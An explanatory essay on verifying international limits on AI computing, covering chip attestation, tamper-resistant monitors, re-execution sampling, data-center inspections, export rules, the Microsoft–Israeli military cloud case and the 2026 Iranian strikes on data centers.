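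US law may soon require location checks. The Chip Security Act is one of three chip-security bills that the Senate may add to the annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

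A location check could help a verifier keep an inventory of the chips at a site and notice when some leave, but it would not show what the chips compute.

### Chips that meter or restrict their work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a second processor that shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all the instructions and data that pass in and out. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data or control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its keys or permanently disable the chip.

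Other proposals would make a chip depend on a license that a regulator has to renew. In one design that Ansari reviews, 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would check the license. At 40,000 transistors per block, the blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. In another, a GPU with an expired license would run at 1% of its normal speed.

None of this is ready. In April 2026 Ansari classed flexHEGs as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with such features need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in 2024. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

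The harder problem may be building a device that rival states both trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. This might raise the extra cost of each chip from 5% to 10%.

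Both sides would also have to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, inspectors from each bloc, and thorough tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time. If the saboteur had altered only one, which might be enough to steal a powerful model, the sample would include it 0.1% of the time.

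| Mechanism | What it can show or do | Stage in 2026 | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attestation | Show that a chip is genuine and runs known firmware | In commercial use, but not secure enough against states | The manufacturer and the chip's key |
| Timed replies | Show that a chip is within some distance of a server | Feasible soon | The chip's key and whoever runs the servers |
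| FlexHEGs | Count operations and enforce limits | Needs research and prototypes | The design, the factory and the enclosure |

Mechanisms that can restrict a chip also give power to whoever controls them. Ansari expects many states to reject chips that a foreign government could switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Running declared work again

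Re-execution tests whether declared work happened as the operator described it. The operator saves records during the work and gives the verifier their hashes. For a training run, a record might contain the model's weights at the start and end of a segment, plus the code and data used in between. The verifier picks segments at random, and trusted machines rerun each one from its starting weights and compare the result with the recorded ending weights. The operator has to hand over the hashes before learning which segments the verifier will pick, because otherwise it could prepare honest records for those segments alone.

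If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an operator divides a run of 10²⁴ operations into 10,000 segments and falsifies the records for 1% of them. A verifier who repeats 300 segments chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This takes 3% of the original computation, or about 21 hours on 1,000 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3 ÷ p checks, where p is the fraction of records that are false. If only one record were false, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it, but that record could account for only 0.01% of the run.

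The formula also gives the 63% figure for altered chips, where p is the share of devices sampled (0.001) and n is the number of altered chips (1,000).

Re-execution cannot by itself rule out undeclared work, because that work leaves no record for the verifier to sample. The verifier also has to account for all of the chips' time. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier confirms declared work for 90% of that time, 720,000 chip-hours remain. At 40% of peak speed, those hours are enough for about 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for an entire training run.

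The operator could also overstate how long declared work took. If a job takes 80 hours on trusted machines but the operator logs 100, the operator could have spent the other 20 on a hidden job, or its network could have been slow. A power meter helps only somewhat, because the energy per operation varies so much.

Finally, an operator might design the declared program to mislead. A job labeled as a harmless simulation could reproduce perfectly while doing part of a prohibited computation. Baker and colleagues list tests for such deceptive code and data among the problems researchers still have to solve.

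### Why the same model can give different answers

Re-execution is easiest when the same inputs always give the same outputs, but AI chips often don't behave this way because they round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a longer format, which makes these differences much smaller but does not remove them.

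The order of the additions can depend on how many users' requests the server processes together. If two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In training, small differences can grow from step to step, which is a reason to keep the segments short.

A verifier can avoid much of this problem by feeding the recorded answer back into the model and checking, at each position, whether the model could plausibly have chosen the recorded token. Trusted machines can check all the positions in parallel, as in prefill, so checking takes less time than generating the answer did. If the model chooses tokens partly at random, the operator also has to record the random numbers.

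Unless the software makes outputs exactly repeatable, the remaining differences between runs leave a dishonest operator a little room to hide data, as in the gateway design of Cankaya and colleagues. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggested verifying inference first and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

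### What inspectors can do

Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start work immediately if states gave them access. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. They could also request an attestation from each chip while standing in front of it, which would link the chip's signed identity to a place in a rack.

Inspectors do not need to open every rack. If 5% of the roughly 760 racks at a 55,000-chip site contained undeclared equipment, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those racks 95% of the time.

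Cables show which chips can work together. Inspectors could follow the cables from the racks to the switches and compare what they find with the operator's network plan. If an agreement limits the bandwidth between groups of chips, they would look for cables that bypass the limit. If it relies on network taps, they would check that every cable leaving the site passes through one. One optional field in Nvidia's attestation result lists a GPU's connections to nearby switches, so inspectors could check some connections electronically.

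Inspectors can also compare the building with its design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. They would measure rooms and trace power feeds and cooling pipes. A building with transformers and cooling for 30 megawatts but only 20 megawatts of declared computers needs an explanation. The spare capacity might be for backup or future expansion, or it might serve a room missing from the plans.

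Surprise matters for some of these checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits and argues that operators could remove evidence before a visit they expect. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the argument is sound. Moving thousands of chips would take days, but an operator could stop a program in seconds, so even a surprise visit may not catch prohibited software while it runs.

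Meters and cameras monitor the data center between visits. Inspectors can put a fast power meter between the chips and any energy storage that would hide the regular power swings of training. Seals and cameras can show whether anyone has opened a server or bypassed the meter. An inspector could also be present when reference recordings of declared work are made.

Staff can explain things that no instrument measures, such as why a group of machines was busy all weekend. Inspectors can interview them separately and compare their answers with the logs. Baker and colleagues also propose confidential channels through which staff could report violations. If 100 people knew about a hidden training run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. But a government would choose people for their loyalty and could threaten all of them at once,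 so the actual chance could be much lower.

Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, unlike most chip-based methods, but it takes a lot of labor. The most demanding form, which adds destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring against active deception, is not yet feasible.

### Combining six layers

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, divide verification into four tasks. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that models and their outputs came from the computation the operator described, and that the models, data and code have the required properties. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier must account for all computing at known sites and check that no large hidden sites exist. Each of their six layers of evidence could eventually cover all four tasks.

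| Layer | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Could leave the smallest margin of error | Untrusted suppliers, and insecure chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Some versions could fit existing clusters | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-execution | Could fit existing clusters | Needs trusted machines and better models of workloads |
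| Whistleblower programs | Could start with little preparation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Simple, with precedents | Some people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | May need no cooperation from the other side | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

With several layers, an operator who defeats one may be caught by another, but the layers are not fully independent. Both the network taps and the sensors would probably need trusted machines to analyze their data, so a flaw in those machines could weaken both layers. Interviews and whistleblowing could also fail together, because staff who lie in interviews are unlikely to become whistleblowers.

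The layers also differ in how soon they could work. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence to provide some assurance with little preparation. They think operators will probably be able to evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their proposals cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which excludes small fine-tuning runs.

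### Protecting the operator's secrets

Operators have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their machines. A copy of a model's weights could be worth billions of dollars to a rival, customers expect privacy, and the layout of a cluster may be a trade secret. Even attestation reveals some information, since Nvidia's service collects each GPU's unique identity and the network address the request came from.

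Inspectors can count chips and trace cables without reading any code, but re-execution is more sensitive because the trusted machines need the operator's weights and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data center that both sides trust not to leak this information, but call it "a tall order." Confidential computing could help by running only code that both sides have approved and hiding the data from both. However, they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

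The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for limited-access inspection. Under its managed access rules, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, remove confidential papers, and ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of entering all of them. A data center operator could similarly cover screens and labels and let inspectors choose 60 of the 760 racks to inspect. The inspectors must make the choice because the formula for random sampling does not apply to racks that the operator selects.

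An operator could also put military work in a separate building that inspectors do not enter. This protects military secrets and makes it easier to open the rest of the site, but the verifier then has to assume that the closed building might do anything its hardware allows. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s in a 10-megawatt building could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. An agreement would have to limit the building to fewer than 80 H100s to keep it below that total for a year, but could allow almost 8,000 if the limit were 10²⁶ operations. Separate buildings are therefore a realistic compromise for an agreement that restricts only the largest training runs, provided inspectors can meter the building's power and check its outside cables to make sure it is not computing jointly with other buildings.

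## Telling military tenants from civilian ones

Inspectors can meter a separate military building's power without going inside, but a good deal of military computing runs in commercial data centers beside civilian work. The US military buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, and all four companies also sell to banks, shops and hospitals. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, values the contract at $9 billion. It also says that Amazon hosts the US military's Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir created, and that Ukraine runs its battlefield management system, Delta, on a public cloud.

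### Tenant, end use and site

"Military" can describe the tenant, the work or the site. A tenant is military if it is an armed force or a defense ministry. Work is military if its output serves a military activity, whoever ordered it. A site is military if the operator reserves it for such work. A data center can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

An army that runs its payroll in a data center is a military tenant, but its payroll system does the same calculations as a supermarket chain's and may run in the same building. The army's system would fall under a ban on renting chips to foreign armies but not under a ban on using AI to choose targets.

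A private contractor that trains an image classifier to find vehicles in aerial photographs is a civilian tenant. But if an air force uses the classifier to find targets, the work has a military end use. The contractor might also sell the classifier to insurers, who use it to count flooded cars. It might not find its air force customer until after training.

When an AI company rents chips to run a commercial language model, the company is the tenant. An army that uses the model is the company's customer and may not appear in the cloud provider's records. The same model may process a request for help planning an attack right before a student's request for help with an essay.

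| Example | Military tenant | Military end use | Reserved site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army payroll | Yes | Administrative, so it depends on how the rule defines military use | Not necessarily |
| Contractor's image classifier | No | Yes, if an armed force uses it for operations | Depends on the contract |
| Commercial model with both kinds of customer | No | For some requests | Usually not |

### The same model on the same chips

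Suppose a server is answering a batch of 32 requests, 31 from civilians and one from an air force planner. All 32 go through the same multiplications, so a probe on the chip's power cable measures one combined current, no part of which can be attributed to the planner's request.

The air force's use of the chips would not be recognizable from outside measurements, even if it had the chips to itself. The model's design and the serving software determine which operations the chips perform, and both can be the same for every customer. Customers' requests do differ in length, timing and content. Kimpson and colleagues found that the values in a matrix affect how much energy a chip uses to multiply it, but there is no reason to think that soldiers' questions produce a distinctive set of values.

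The timing of a cluster's activity might hint at a military tenant, for example if it became busy whenever an air force flew. But news organizations, airlines and oil traders are also busier during a war, and the operator could be moving work in from another site.

A military tenant might run a model that nobody else uses, and a verifier with a reference recording of that model might recognize it. To identify the tenant, the verifier would still need someone to say whose model it was.

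### Records that identify a customer

A verifier cannot reliably tell who the customer is from the chips, so it has to use mostly records, which differ in what they can establish.

A contract names the buyer and may restrict what the buyer does with the service. It usually includes less detail about where the work will run. The US military's contract with Amazon, for example, does not make every Amazon data center a military one. If an army buys through a contractor or a reseller, the contract also may not name the final user.

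Billing records are more specific and can show which account used which service, how much and in which region. Heim and colleagues argue that such records could link computation to real people and organizations after an incident. They add that a provider cannot confirm finer details, such as the kind of data in a training run, without access to the customer's code and data. Their scheme leaves out services that offer a ready-made model, so it would not identify an army that only uses someone else's chatbot.

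Accreditation is an authority's formal approval of a service to handle data of a certain sensitivity. Approval for secret military data is good evidence that the operator wants military customers, but it does not prove that any military data is there. The approval may also describe how the operator must separate military customers' machines from others.

Rules about where data may be stored can help rule out military tenants at some sites. The United States requires its military's cloud contractors to keep data in the country, unless the data is on military premises or an official authorizes another location. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, concludes that the US military is unlikely to use commercial sites in the Gulf for its most sensitive operations. However, an outsider might not know about an exception, and other armed forces have their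 own rules.

If only people with security clearances can administer a cluster or enter its hall, the operator has probably reserved it for government work, but the tenant could still be a tax authority or a nuclear laboratory. A dedicated building on a military base is stronger evidence of a military tenant. Even then, the machines inside might be processing medical records or spare-parts orders.

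Regular traffic between a commercial cluster and a defense ministry's network suggests a military user, but the ministry may be using the cluster for routine administration, such as ordering food. If a contractor used the cluster on the military's behalf, the traffic would lead only to the contractor's office.

Several of these records can agree and still be wrong. A contract, an invoice and an access list may all repeat the name the customer gave when it opened the account, and that name may belong to a front company. Records also go out of date. RUSI notes that cloud companies promote their services as always available, so work can move between regions and buildings almost without interruption. A record that correctly places a military workload in one building may be wrong the next day.

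### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A provider can know that its tenant is military without knowing what the tenant is doing. Microsoft was in this position in 2025 with the Israel Ministry of Defense, which bought software, professional services, Azure cloud storage and computing, and AI services such as translation.

Employees and members of the public had raised concerns that the Israeli military was using these services to target civilians in Gaza. That May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people there, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. Its internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm had included interviews with dozens of employees and an assessment of documents.

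Microsoft also said it could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies provide, or see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore did not cover either of these.

On August 6, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such use. Nine days later, the company announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

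In September, Microsoft's president, Smith, gave employees the first results in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The company had never accessed the ministry's content, so nobody at Microsoft had opened the stored files to check whether they were phone calls.

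The records contained evidence of the ministry's Azure storage consumption in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith said this supported "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, which is weaker than confirming the surveillance.

The weaker wording fits the evidence. A storage bill shows the volume stored and the region. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) could hold about 280 million hours of phone calls at 8 kilobits a second or an archive of satellite images, and the bill could be the same. An unusually large volume makes an allegation of mass recording more believable, but someone has to make the allegation first. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

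Microsoft therefore chose some of the limits. An inspector with legal authority to read the files might have learned more, if the customer had not encrypted them with its own keys. But the inspector would have had to act quickly, because the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to the Guardian's reporting as summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

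Microsoft continued to serve the Israeli government, including through its cybersecurity work. The company had objected to a particular use of its services rather than to having a military tenant.

Providers sometimes have better evidence of end use because a customer has to ask them for something. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Microsoft gave Israel limited emergency support to help rescue hostages, beyond the terms of its commercial contracts. It approved some requests and refused others. Such a request records the customer's stated purpose but doesn't prove what the customer did.

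### What US export rules require a provider to know

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers US export controls, asks chip sellers and cloud providers to make similar judgments about customers they may know much less well. Many of the controls concern companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

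BIS (2025) warned in a May 13 policy statement that some activities may require a license when a party has "knowledge" that an AI model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction end use or user. One such activity is supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a company from the listed countries. Another is transferring a provider's existing chips to a new use or user for the same kind of training. The warning also covers Americans who support such training, for example by working on it under a contract.

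A seller has to consider where the customer has its headquarters, whether the chips will be used for training, and what the finished model will do. A power meter might help show whether the chips are being used for training. The model's later use is much harder to establish, because the model may not exist when the seller ships the chips.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and the authorities can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. BIS says explicitly that exporters may not "self-blind", so a cloud provider that suspects a customer of working for an intelligence service cannot protect itself by declining to ask. But BIS's statement does not require providers to prove that every customer is harmless.

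BIS issued separate guidance on warning signs and background checks at the same time. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the US law firm Wiley, reports that the guidance recommends extra review of data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips. A site above this threshold has the capacity to train a large model for a country of concern, but its size doesn't suggest that it will.

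The rule in effect since November 19, 2026 uses a different test. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that nobody could ship to it without a license. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, narrows this gap. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier has "knowledge" that the site will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

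BIS justifies the rule by the danger that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. But the rule does not require a supplier to find out whether a customer's work is military. It uses the location of a company's headquarters as a proxy for the risk.

| Fact | May 2025 statement | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where the customer is based | Headquarters | Headquarters and those of the ultimate parent |
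| Amount of computing power | No threshold | More than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance |
| Workload | Training | Any, except commercial recommender systems |
| Military use | Military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction end use or user | Not part of the test |

The threshold comes from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to

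12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take about 38 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. They would draw less than a megawatt, too little for satellites to detect reliably. A regulator would have to use a provider's accounts to find a customer running a job of this size.

The provider has to add up the computing power it supplies to these companies across "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work as a single system. It also has to consider indirect access, so it needs to know whether a customer is reselling capacity. The rule also applies if the use of the chips changes after delivery. According to Morrison Foerster, a data center that was already serving such customers above the threshold has 90 days from the rule's effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue.

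Ownership may be the hardest of these facts to establish. BIS expects data centers, chip factories and exporters to check for direct and indirect ownership or control. A subsidiary in Dubai with a parent in Shenzhen falls under the rule, even if all its staff and customers are in Dubai. BIS had already made the same point about direct chip sales in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May.

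The license requirement depends partly on end use, because it has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see in online shops and on social media. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. A provider that relies on the exception has to know what the customer's software is for, but a customer that wants to avoid the requirement has a reason to describe other work as a recommender system.

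If the aim is to stop military use, the headquarters test can cover civilian tenants and miss military ones. It covers a Chinese games company that wants to generate scenery. It misses a front company for a foreign army if the company's registered owners are elsewhere and the provider's checks do not expose them. Controls based on military end use still apply to the front company, but only if someone knows about the use. However, providers can usually apply the headquarters test using company registers, without looking at any customer's data.

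A separate rule for chip sales to China, which BIS issued in January 2026, combines the two approaches. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, allows a sale only if it complies with the controls on military users and uses. It also requires the buyer to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

### "Use" and "purpose" in the law of armed conflict

In wartime, an enemy may ask whether a data center is military to decide whether to bomb it. Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks on civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if its "nature, location, purpose or use" contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol,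 but Just Security explains that the same definition binds them as customary law.

For data centers, the important words are "use", which means what an object is doing now, and "purpose", which means its intended future use. A data center that runs a targeting system can qualify through its use, and one that an army has firmly arranged to move into next month can qualify through its purpose. A mere possibility of military work is not enough, because almost any data center would then qualify.

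Past military work does not by itself make a data center a lawful target. If a data center trained a military model last year and now serves only civilians, destroying it would not stop the army from using the model. Even a perfect recording of that training run would not show that the building is a lawful target today.

A military contract is not decisive either because, according to Just Security, the particular building must serve the army now or be certain to in the future. An attacker therefore needs evidence about the site as well as about the company that owns it.

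The contribution to military action can be fairly small. Storing and processing military intelligence would clearly be enough, and so would running AI for military operations. Storing personnel files on civilian government employees who have nothing to do with military capability, such as park rangers, would not be enough. An army payroll falls in between, because soldiers need to be paid, but an attacker would have trouble showing that late salaries gave it a definite battlefield advantage.

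The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether an object is civilian or military must presume it is civilian. The attacker must also determine which it is before attacking.

If part of a shared data center makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage, the whole building becomes a military objective. The attacker still has to decide whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible target in this comparison, but the International Committee of the Red Cross says that attackers must. On the committee's view, an attacker has to estimate how many servers are civilian as well as whether any are military. The attacker also has to consider backups, because destroying one copy of military data gains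 little if others survive elsewhere.

### The attacks on data centers in 2026

These questions became urgent on March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division. The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran the day before. Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). People in the Emirates lost access to services including banking and food-delivery apps.

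Iranian state television said the attack was meant to highlight the centers' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence" activities (The Intercept, 2026). In the translation that Just Security uses, the aim was to "identify" this role, which would imply that Iran did not yet know it. According to Lawfare, Iran also argued that the US military had hosted systems for intelligence analysis and war simulations at the sites.

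That argument was specific enough for someone with access to the sites to check, but no public evidence supports it. Just Security found no public information that any armed forces in the conflict had used these data centers. RUSI thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether Israel or the United States was using them. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that commercial data centers can become military objectives, but says the public record does not establish that these strikes were lawful.

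The circumstantial evidence of military use is mixed. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, and reports suggested that it used Anthropic's Claude during the operation. Just Security presumes that Claude ran in Amazon data centers, though not necessarily in the Gulf. Nearby computers can respond faster, which is a reason to run time-sensitive AI close to the fighting. But the rules on where US military data may be kept make the Gulf sites an unlikely place to store it. Just Security concludes that if any military used the sites, it was more likely running AI there than storing data.

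In its later threats, Iran identified companies more clearly than military workloads. After the March attacks, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. On March 31, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the facilities of 18 US companies, which it accused of supplying targeting data for assassinations. The Guard then claimed to have struck an Oracle site in Dubai and an Amazon site in Bahrain, but IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* reported that nobody could independently verify this. The Guard later claimed another attack on Amazon's Bahrain site. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reported that the Guard described that attack as retaliation for US strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant, a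 reason unrelated to what the data center was computing.

The other side attacked data centers too. Lawfare notes that US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two on March 5.

After the first strikes, Amazon advised its customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict. Any military tenant in the damaged buildings could have moved its work too, so even accurate intelligence about who was using them on March 1 might soon have been out of date.

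## Why measurements of hardware do not reveal intent

Suppose a verifier had a perfect meter on every chip in a data center and could work out exactly which computation each chip ran. The verifier might still not know why anyone ran it. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Measurements of hardware register the physical effects of running a program, such as current, heat and the volume of traffic.
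2. Two runs of the same code on the same data have the same physical effects, whatever the reasons for running them.
3. Some uses that a rule would treat differently can involve such runs.

Hardware measurements alone cannot always separate permitted uses from prohibited ones. A company that wants to repair security flaws in its web server might give a language model the server's code and ask for a list of flaws. A criminal who wants to break into other people's servers might give the same model the same code and the same request. The chips do the same multiplications in both cases, and the uses differ only in what people do with the answer.

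### Testing the premises

Power meters and thermometers plainly register only physical effects, but whether all measurements do depends on what counts as a measurement. A network tap that captures unencrypted text also registers a physical signal, but the verifier learns about the computation's use by reading the text. If reading text counts as measurement, the argument that measurements do not reveal intent is weaker, so it is clearer to treat prompts and outputs separately from hardware measurements.

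The claim that identical runs have identical effects is not literally true. Two recordings of one program differ because the chip is warmer or the probe is noisier. But these differences come from the equipment, not from anyone's reasons. If I is the intent, W is the work and M is the measurement, then

P(M | W, I) = P(M | W)

Once the verifier knows what work ran, knowing the intent would not help predict the reading. A reading can therefore carry information about intent only where different intents lead to different work. Better instruments let the verifier measure the work more accurately, but even a perfect instrument cannot remove this limit. "Work" here must include when, where and at what scale the job ran, because those also affect the readings.

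The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because many uses do involve different work. According to *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), military and commercial drones use different models from the ones that leading AI companies develop, but civilian and military models are likely to be similar in scientific, engineering and military research. Uses can also differ in their data. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a flexHEG, the tamper-resistant monitor they propose for AI chips, could block training on certain risky biological data outside controlled facilities. More speculatively, they think the device might detect that it is operating a military drone and lock itself. To do either, the device would have to examine data inside the machine, which a power meter cannot do.

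The premise is therefore weak for specialized software and strong for general-purpose models. The more kinds of work people give one model, the more often permitted and prohibited uses will look the same from outside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this to biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

### How far evidence should move a verifier

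Where uses tend to differ, a measurement can make one of them more probable without settling the matter. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the use is prohibited ÷ chance of the evidence if it is permitted)

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a tenant is renting chips for a prohibited military project and a 90% chance that the project is civilian. The odds of a military project are 1 to 9. If a power recording is equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a military project stays at 10%, however precise the recording is. An inspector then finds a document that is five times as likely if the project is military. The odds become 5 to 9, and the probability rises to 5 ÷ 14, or about 36%.

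| Invented evidence, starting from 10% | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| A power recording that fits both uses equally | 1 | 10% |
| The cluster tends to be busier when an air force is flying | 2 | 18% |
| One document that is five times likelier under military use | 5 | 36% |
| Two such documents from independent sources | 25 | 74% |
| Everything needed to reach 95% | 171 | 95% |

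The figure for two documents holds only if they are independent. If the second is copied from what the customer wrote in the first, the probability remains 36%. An operator who knows which documents inspectors look for can also avoid writing them or produce misleading ones, which moves the likelihood ratio toward 1.

Measurements provide the strongest evidence when they contradict an explanation. For example, if a cluster is said to answer questions from the public but sends out almost no data, the verifier has good evidence against that explanation but little evidence about which of the others is true.

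### Reading prompts and outputs

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research. One is to classify chip activity from signs such as power draw, but Scher expects most realistic definitions of banned research to be too complicated for this. Another is to run automated classifiers over users' prompts and the models' tool use and answers. A verifier can try to infer the end use from these inputs and outputs.

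Many AI companies already use such classifiers to catch prohibited requests. Scher thinks extending them to AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that they had covered everything would be hard. Users can also disguise their requests, and the method works only on chips that somebody monitors. Reading content may also conflict with promises to customers. Because of such promises, Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud without opening the stored files.

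A verifier who could read the text could often tell a translation from a battle plan. But in the web server example, the company and the criminal typed the same words. Later messages might help the verifier tell them apart, for instance if one user asked how to enter a named firm's network unnoticed. A careful criminal would not ask that, or would claim to have the firm's permission.

The identity checks Ansari reviews would also record who ultimately owns a customer and who its key staff are, which is easier to confirm than the customer's stated purpose.

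States will resist the more revealing methods. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control by Vaynman and Volpe, finds that when military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections before they can agree to limits. Daley adds that the same access can show a rival which facilities support national-security work and how fast the inspected country can mobilize its chips. A state that fears this will release less data, and the other side will then want more access to compensate.

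### A weapon defined by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons partly by intent. Under Article II, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore legal, while an identical tank that an army intends to release on its enemies is a chemical weapon, and a chemist could not distinguish the two by testing samples.

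OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this rule the general purpose criterion. It covers any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, including ones not on the treaty's lists. But inspectors need something they can check, so the exception for permitted purposes applies only if the types and quantities of a chemical are consistent with the purpose. If a waterworks needs 10 tonnes of chlorine a year and stores 500, inspectors can demand an explanation for the other 490 without guessing the owner's motives.

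The treaty also uses quantities to decide which plants count as weapons factories. A plant counts if it makes a chemical on the treaty's strictest list. It also counts if it makes another chemical that could be used as a weapon and nobody needs more than one tonne of that chemical a year for permitted purposes.

A verifier could apply the same test to computing. If a hospital rents 10,000 H100s and declares that it uses them to analyze patient records, the verifier has reason to ask why it needs so many. The test is less useful for an AI company, which can plausibly say that it needs all the chips it can get. It also misses harmful work that needs few chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide.

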